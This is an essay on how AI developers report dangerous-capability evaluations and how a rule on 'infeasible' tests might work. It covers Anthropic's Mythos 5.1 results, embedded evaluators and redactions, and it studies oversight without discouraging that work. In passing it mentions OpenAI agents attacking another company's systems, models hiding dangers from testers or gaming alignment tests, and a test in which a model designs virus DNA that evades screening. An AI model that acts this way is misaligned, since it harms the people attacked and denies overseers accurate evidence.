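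In CoBench, the model sees Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages as they stood on some past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic expects a model able to replace its researchers to score at least 85 percent. CoBench is a better replacement than a survey, because the problems are real and have known answers. But Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, even though employees found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful. Anthropic suggested that the score might be an artefact of the test. It was ready to trust its staff's impressions over the new test, although it wasn't dismissing a worrying result, since in this case those impressions pointed towards greater capability.

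METR had ten business days to test Mythos 5.1, half of what the EU code suggests for most outside evaluations. It concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It also said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

Outsiders can check only part of the rest, because Anthropic redacted many of its measures of research speed from the public version of its August report. The company had also changed the threshold in its safety policy since its previous risk report. SiliconANGLE described the danger point as progress twice as fast as it was before AI began to accelerate it. Anthropic said that it had not reached this point, but was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests were saturated and it saw early signs of possible acceleration.

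The dispute has continued. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) noted that METR published an assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic on 5 November, four days before the company released its next model. Mowshowitz (2026) gave the title "We Are Being Gaslit Here" to the section on automated research in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the new system card.

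### A retired test and an inconclusive one

In the same September system card, Anthropic announced that it would retire a biology test. In the test, a model must design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and get past the screening that DNA manufacturers use. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one virus out of ten, and Anthropic had set its lower level of concern at ten.

Anthropic gave a scientific reason for retiring the test. The automatic grading can reject designs that might work and accept some that would not produce a functioning virus, so a score is weak evidence of real danger. The company had raised this concern in earlier system cards and reported the result one more time "for completeness", which is better than leaving the test out without saying so. Retiring the test also meant giving up a reassuring result, so the decision does not look self-serving.

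The remaining automated tests for known biological weapons now give little reassurance. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, compared with 0.22 for human experts. Anthropic had recently updated that test and published results from both versions for two older models. The differences were small, but Opus 5 scored higher on the old version and Mythos 5 scored higher on the new one. An American factory that wants to change its emissions test must make a similar comparison, but it needs EPA's approval before switching.

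Anthropic handled a test of political or commercial influence campaigns less convincingly. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that the company associates with its higher tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both criticisms are fair, but the company presumably knew before it saw the score that the targets were simulated. Anthropic would have been more persuasive if it had said in advance that a high score would not count.

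### Safeguards for dangers that nobody can rule out

A developer that can't tell whether a model is dangerous can treat it as dangerous. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, including filters against weapons questions and better security against theft of the model. It could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, though it had not established that the model could. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic had to show that a model was sufficiently far below a capability threshold, or else act as though the model had passed it. The policy put the burden of persuasion on Anthropic, which also decided whether it had met that burden.

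OpenAI made a similar decision about biological risk when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. In February 2026 it did the same for hacking with GPT-5.3-Codex, because it could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's "High" capability level.

Anthropic still follows the practice, but not for every risk. Its September 2026 system card reports these decisions about Mythos 5.1:

| Risk | Evidence | Decision |
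|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | High scores on most automated tests | Treat the model as capable and apply full safeguards |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Strong design skills, but few original ideas and poor judgement | Threshold not crossed, but restrict some biology research anyway |
| Hacking | Anthropic's strongest model so far, but no new kinds of attack | Lower tier, with extra blocking in the general-access version |
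| Automated AI research | Old tests saturated, and staff report many weaknesses | Threshold not crossed |
| Harmful manipulation | Score in the range for the higher tier | Inconclusive |

The next release kept the precautions for biology and hacking. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the version for all users has strong safeguards in both areas, and organisations must apply for access to the less restricted version.

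For AI research, the burden of proof seems to have moved. Anthropic now says that threshold is met if it determines that a model could replace its research staff, or that AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Under this wording, the threshold is unmet when the evidence is inconclusive, which is the opposite of the 2025 rule. The evidence may justify treating AI research differently, since both METR and Anthropic's staff found clear weaknesses in the model's research, whereas its biology scores were high. But the difference could also partly reflect how disruptive the precautions would be. Filtering weapons questions affects a small share of customers, while precautions against automated research might slow the company's own work.

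The filters impose a fairly small burden. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said that its deliberately cautious safeguards intervened in less than 5 percent of sessions on average (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Withholding a model imposes a much larger burden, and Anthropic did that too in April, when it limited Mythos Preview to a small group of partners because of the model's large increase in capabilities.

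Cheap safeguards make caution easier, but they also weaken the incentive to measure. Anthropic says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the necessary protections are already in place. Unlike a bank that faces a conservative default and can save a lot of money by finding out what it owns, a developer whose filters are already running saves little by finding out whether its model needs them.

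## What an infeasibility rule for AI would have to settle

A developer that reports no measurement of a risk may have been unable to measure it, may have measured it and disliked the result, or may have avoided measuring it for fear of what it would find. Outsiders see the same gap in all three cases. Economists have worked out when such a gap is informative, and their models help explain why infeasibility clauses attract false claims.

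### When silence gives a firm away

In separate articles in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that a firm can't gain by withholding evidence if everyone knows the firm has it and can't forge it. Suppose passengers know that every ski lift operator has scanned its cable. They assume that a silent operator's cable is about average for silent operators. Operators with better cables than that publish their scans, which lowers the average for the rest. This repeats until only the operator with the worst cable stays silent, so passengers can treat silence as bad news.

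In a 1985 article, Ronald Dye changed one assumption by allowing that some firms really have no evidence. Outsiders then can't be sure why a firm is silent, so firms with bad results can pass as firms with no results. An infeasibility clause creates the same conditions because it gives every firm an acceptable reason for having no evidence.

In a hypothetical group of 100 firms that must each run a safety test, 20 can't run it, 50 get good results and 30 get bad ones. If firms can claim infeasibility without effort or penalty and nobody checks, the 30 with bad results will claim it too. The regulator then receives 50 claims, 60 percent of them false.

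The false claims also harm the honest firms. Suppose a bad result means a 10 percent chance of a serious accident and a good result means 1 percent. If the 20 firms that can't test are otherwise like the rest, their average risk is about 4.4 percent. A regulator that can't tell the claims apart would put all 50 firms at about 7.8 percent, which is too high for the honest firms and too low for those with bad results.

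Those 30 firms had all run the test. Steven Shavell pointed out in 1994 that firms also choose whether to acquire information, and that a duty to disclose whatever they find gives them less reason to look. In the example, a firm that can test but hasn't yet done so has a 37.5 percent chance of a bad result. If a bad result would cost it €50 million, testing carries an expected loss of almost €19 million, plus the price of the test. A penalty for lying would not affect a firm that never tests, because it can truthfully say that it has no data, so the rule has to require firms to attempt the test.

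Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner suggested a remedy in a 1989 article about contracts. When a contract leaves something out, a court fills the gap with a standard term. They argued that courts should sometimes choose a term that the better-informed party dislikes, so that it has to reveal what it knows in order to avoid the term. The Basel Committee's charge for opaque funds works in much the same way.

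### What it takes to deter a false claim

A firm with a bad result will compare what it gains by hiding the result with what the claim costs. The false claim doesn't pay if

penalty ≥ (gain − fallback cost) / chance of detection

With a gain of €50 million, a fallback that costs €10 million and a 20 percent chance of detection, the penalty must reach €200 million. (This assumes that a firm keeps its gain even if the regulator catches it. If the regulator can take the gain back, €150 million is enough.) A regulator can reduce the necessary penalty by making the fallback more expensive or by catching more false claims:

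| Chance of detection | Fallback cost per firm | Penalty needed | Total fallback cost for the 20 honest firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | €10 million | €200 million | €200 million |
| 20% | €30 million | €100 million | €600 million |
| 20% | €50 million | None | €1 billion |
| 80% | €10 million | €50 million | €200 million |

An expensive fallback deters false claims even without a penalty, but the 20 honest firms then pay a total of €1 billion for a problem they can't solve. Better detection doesn't raise their fallback costs, though somebody has to pay for the investigators. Large penalties can hurt honest firms too. If the judge wrongly rejects 5 percent of true claims as lies, a €200 million penalty costs each honest firm €10 million on average, as much as the fallback.

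The EU AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of turnover, so the maximum fine reaches €200 million only for companies with a turnover above about €6.7 billion. Having to withdraw a model from the market might cost a developer far more. But the fallback is often cheap in AI. If a developer already runs the filters it would need for a dangerous model, its fallback cost is close to zero and the necessary penalty rises to €250 million.

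### Where AI differs

The example has 100 firms, but the drafters of the EU code's safety chapter expected it to apply to about 5 to 15. With so few firms, a regulator could examine every claim instead of one dossier in twenty, which should raise the chance of detecting a false one. But it could not use a handful of cases to estimate what share of claims are false, and every rejection would start a public dispute with a powerful company.

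A lack of validated methods brings the chance of detection back down. An American factory can test a new emissions method against an accepted one, but AI has few accepted methods to compare with. Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled ways to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the model to do well on them. A regulator could therefore read every record and still not know whether a missing result would have been bad, though it could more easily find out whether the developer had tried to get one.

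Methods for testing AI also go out of date quickly. The NRC can excuse a nuclear plant for ten years from examining part of a weld because the weld and the probe change slowly. A claim that an AI test is infeasible might stop being true within three months, or the test might have become too easy to be informative by then. A duty to return to the preferred method does little good if that method no longer works, so a rule for AI should also state what the developer has to find out.

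Finally, the evidence is inside the company. A lift regulator can bring its own scanner, but outsiders usually see an AI model only when it is nearly finished. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company's systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a nearly finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, added that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally. An outsider who knows nothing about that period can't say which measurements were possible then.

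Some devices from other fields survive these differences better than others:

| Device | Where it comes from | Would it work for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| An attempt before any claim | Nuclear welds | Yes, since many tests take days or weeks |
| A commitment before the result is known | Farm animals | Yes, because developers often see a score before deciding whether the test counts |
| A range when no single figure is reliable | Farm animals | Yes, wherever anyone can make an estimate |
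| A presumption based on what similar firms do | Accounting policies | Yes for access and procedures, less so for methods that only one developer has tried |
| A conservative default | Opaque funds | Yes, if the precautions are a real burden |
| A trial of the old and new methods together | Factory emissions | Partly, since two tests can agree and both be wrong |
| A formula for the value of accuracy | EU carbon market | Not yet, because few AI tests have a known uncertainty and the errors have no market price |
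| Permission that lasts for years | Nuclear welds, small plants in the carbon market | No |

The presumption based on similar firms could already apply to outside access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models wrote before answering. Another large developer would therefore have difficulty showing that such access is infeasible.

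### Three possible judges

A developer's judgement of its own claim is least reliable when the evidence is close to the threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

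METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. The evidence was close to evenly balanced, which Justice O'Connor said is rare in court. Because Anthropic's policy counts the threshold as unmet when the evidence is inconclusive, the doubt favoured the company. If Anthropic had needed to show that its models were below the threshold, the same evidence might well have led to the opposite result.

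The EU AI Office is independent of AI developers and has legal powers over them, but its 40 or so safety staff have many other duties. It could probably handle a dozen well-documented infeasibility claims a year, but it would struggle if developers contested every decision.

Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute have more technical experience with the models, but they depend more on the companies' cooperation. An institute that works with a developer by agreement risks losing access if it often rejects that developer's claims of infeasibility. It would be better suited to advising a regulator than to deciding those claims itself, unless a legislature gave it the power to demand evidence.

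### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer but for another organisation, might be able to fill the gap. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic said evaluators need expertise and should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. It also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture on more limited terms.

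Сизов (2026) reports in Ukrainian, in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that the six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them like colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

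A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a programme with four organisations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but the agreements give less access than that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

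| Evaluator | Subject | What the developer controls | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Redactions in narrow categories | Its assessments, with its opinion of any redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert oversight (six staff, four months) | Which employees it may freely talk to, and redaction of confidential information | Two reports, including an account of what it couldn't assess |
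| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward | The agreed scope and access, within which METR sets its own priorities | Its findings, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests (six weeks from early December) | Approval of staff, any extra access, and redaction of non-public information | Results for released models only |
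| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | The work mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers | Some findings as the work proceeds |

Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers only its computing costs, equipment and office space. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes over access or redactions to that committee.

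Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to publicly explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind the finding. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

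That restriction would matter a great deal in a dispute over feasibility. Suppose OpenAI called a test infeasible and one of its engineers told Apollo that the test would take a week. Apollo could not publish the engineer's estimate without OpenAI's confirmation or other proof. It could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but readers would not know what.

Critics also object to the limits on informal contact. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also noted, correctly, that no standards yet exist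 for this kind of evaluation, which gives some reason to start with a pilot.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published the principles it wanted assessors to follow, including allowing time to fix problems before findings are published. Such a delay makes sense when an assessor finds a security hole, but less sense when the finding is that a developer could have run a test, because an attacker could seldom exploit that information.

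### What the redactions hide

Even an evaluator with deep access may be unable to show the public why it reached its conclusions. METR was free to share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment, a broader right than it had described three weeks earlier.

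Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". On the same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a reason for not publishing information does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

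Byrne's distinction seems right and would apply equally to a regulator. Anthropic's concern about competitors is reasonable, particularly if the redacted details would help them build more powerful models. But a judge who sees only what competitors may see can't decide whether a measurement was infeasible. An infeasibility rule therefore has to require that the judge see the unredacted evidence, and specify separately what the public sees.

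Evaluators disagree about what they should do with their access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims and report the results publicly. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks most of those claims are too vague to verify, so she would rather evaluators produced new evidence and published as much of it as possible. That would let outside scientists judge the evaluators as well as the companies, and make it harder for a developer to benefit from choosing a friendly evaluator.

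Apollo's approach suits infeasibility claims better than it suits broad claims about safety. "We couldn't run this test before release" is specific, and an evaluator with access to the developer's code and staff can check it. But none of the announced agreements gives an evaluator the power to decide such a claim, and each developer agreed to the terms its evaluators work under. The experiment with auditors in Gujarat suggests that someone other than the developer should assign and pay the evaluators. Embedded evaluators would be most useful as expert witnesses for a regulator that makes the decision.

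### Should developers have to prove it?

The essay *Shifting the burden of proof* argued against letting companies release a model as long as outside testers find nothing wrong with it. It argued that a dangerous release could do permanent harm, whereas caution would only delay the benefits of a safe one. Testers may also miss dangers, especially if a model hides them, and they have less money, expertise and access than developers. The essay compared AI with medicines, where companies already bear the burden of proof.

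*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to put this into practice. In a safety case, a system counts as unsafe until the developer argues convincingly otherwise. The developer chooses its own methods, so regulators don't have to name tests that may soon be out of date. This partly removes the need for an infeasibility clause, because a missing test weakens the developer's argument. But reviewers still have to decide how much it weakens the argument, which depends on whether the developer could have run the test.

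These proposals concern a heavier burden of proof than an infeasibility clause does. An infeasibility clause only makes a developer prove why it couldn't run a particular test, which it can do with records of what it tried, even if the model's safety remains uncertain. A critic could fairly say that a strict requirement to prove an advanced AI system safe would amount to a ban, because nobody knows how to do that. This objection is much weaker against an infeasibility clause.

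False precision is also a danger. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case in which the developer must show that the chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people is below one in 10 million a year. Establishing that from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 30 million years of use without such an event, so the developer would have to rely on a model full of assumptions. They acknowledge that some critics think safety cases give false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work. A regulator can reduce false precision by asking for ranges and the reasons behind them, and proving infeasibility doesn't usually require estimating the probability of a disaster.

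Large companies would find the burden easier to bear. Documenting a claim at a cost of €2 million would take 0.2 percent of annual revenue from a company with €1 billion, but 4 percent from one with €50 million. A legislature can exempt small developers, as California partly does with its $500 million revenue threshold, and a regulator can publish its decisions so that later applicants don't have to prove the same point again. These measures deal with most of the objection. But an exemption based only on revenue would also cover a small company that builds a very dangerous model, which is a reason to base it on the model's capabilities as well.

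The objection about delay is harder to answer. Drug regulators face constant criticism for keeping useful medicines from patients, and a slow AI regulator could hold back models that help doctors or scientists. A strict deadline for the regulator would help, and so would letting developers release a model with full safeguards while they wait for a decision. But a careful developer might still fall behind a less careful one in a country without the rule. A national regulator can't do much about that, though having to run one more test is unlikely to determine which developer gets ahead.

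The regulator may also lack the expertise to judge a claim of infeasibility. Buhl and colleagues say that governments and developers still have to build the capacity to review safety cases. Putting the burden of persuasion on the developer helps a little, because an unconvinced official can refuse the claim without refuting it. It doesn't help if the official approves claims because they are long and technical, or refuses them for fear of blame. Expert opinions and published reasons would make both mistakes easier to spot, but the regulator would still need staff who understand the evidence.

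### An illustrative clause

The clause below only illustrates how a legislature might settle the five questions, and its numbers are placeholders. It leaves out cost as a ground for claiming infeasibility because nobody yet has a good formula for valuing a better AI measurement. It would also need a penalty for false claims, since the safeguards in its fourth paragraph may burden some developers very little.

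1. A developer may replace a required evaluation only if it has tried to carry out the evaluation and failed, or if the attempt would itself endanger people. An evaluation fails if its result can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.
2. The developer must submit records of the attempt and show that its claim is more likely than not to be true. It may not rely on a flaw that it knew about before it saw the result, unless it reported the flaw at that time. If another developer has completed a comparable evaluation in the past 12 months, the regulator will presume that the evaluation is feasible.
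3. The regulator will decide within 20 business days, after reading the opinion of an independent evaluator. The regulator will choose the evaluator and pay it from a levy on all developers. Both will see the evidence without redactions, and the regulator will publish its reasons.
4. Until the regulator accepts a substitute evaluation, the developer must treat the model as having the dangerous capability in question and apply the corresponding safeguards. It may release the model with those safeguards if the regulator misses its deadline.
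5. Permission covers one model. It ends after six months, or when the developer releases a more capable model if that happens sooner. The developer must then attempt the required evaluation again, or a newer one that serves the same purpose.
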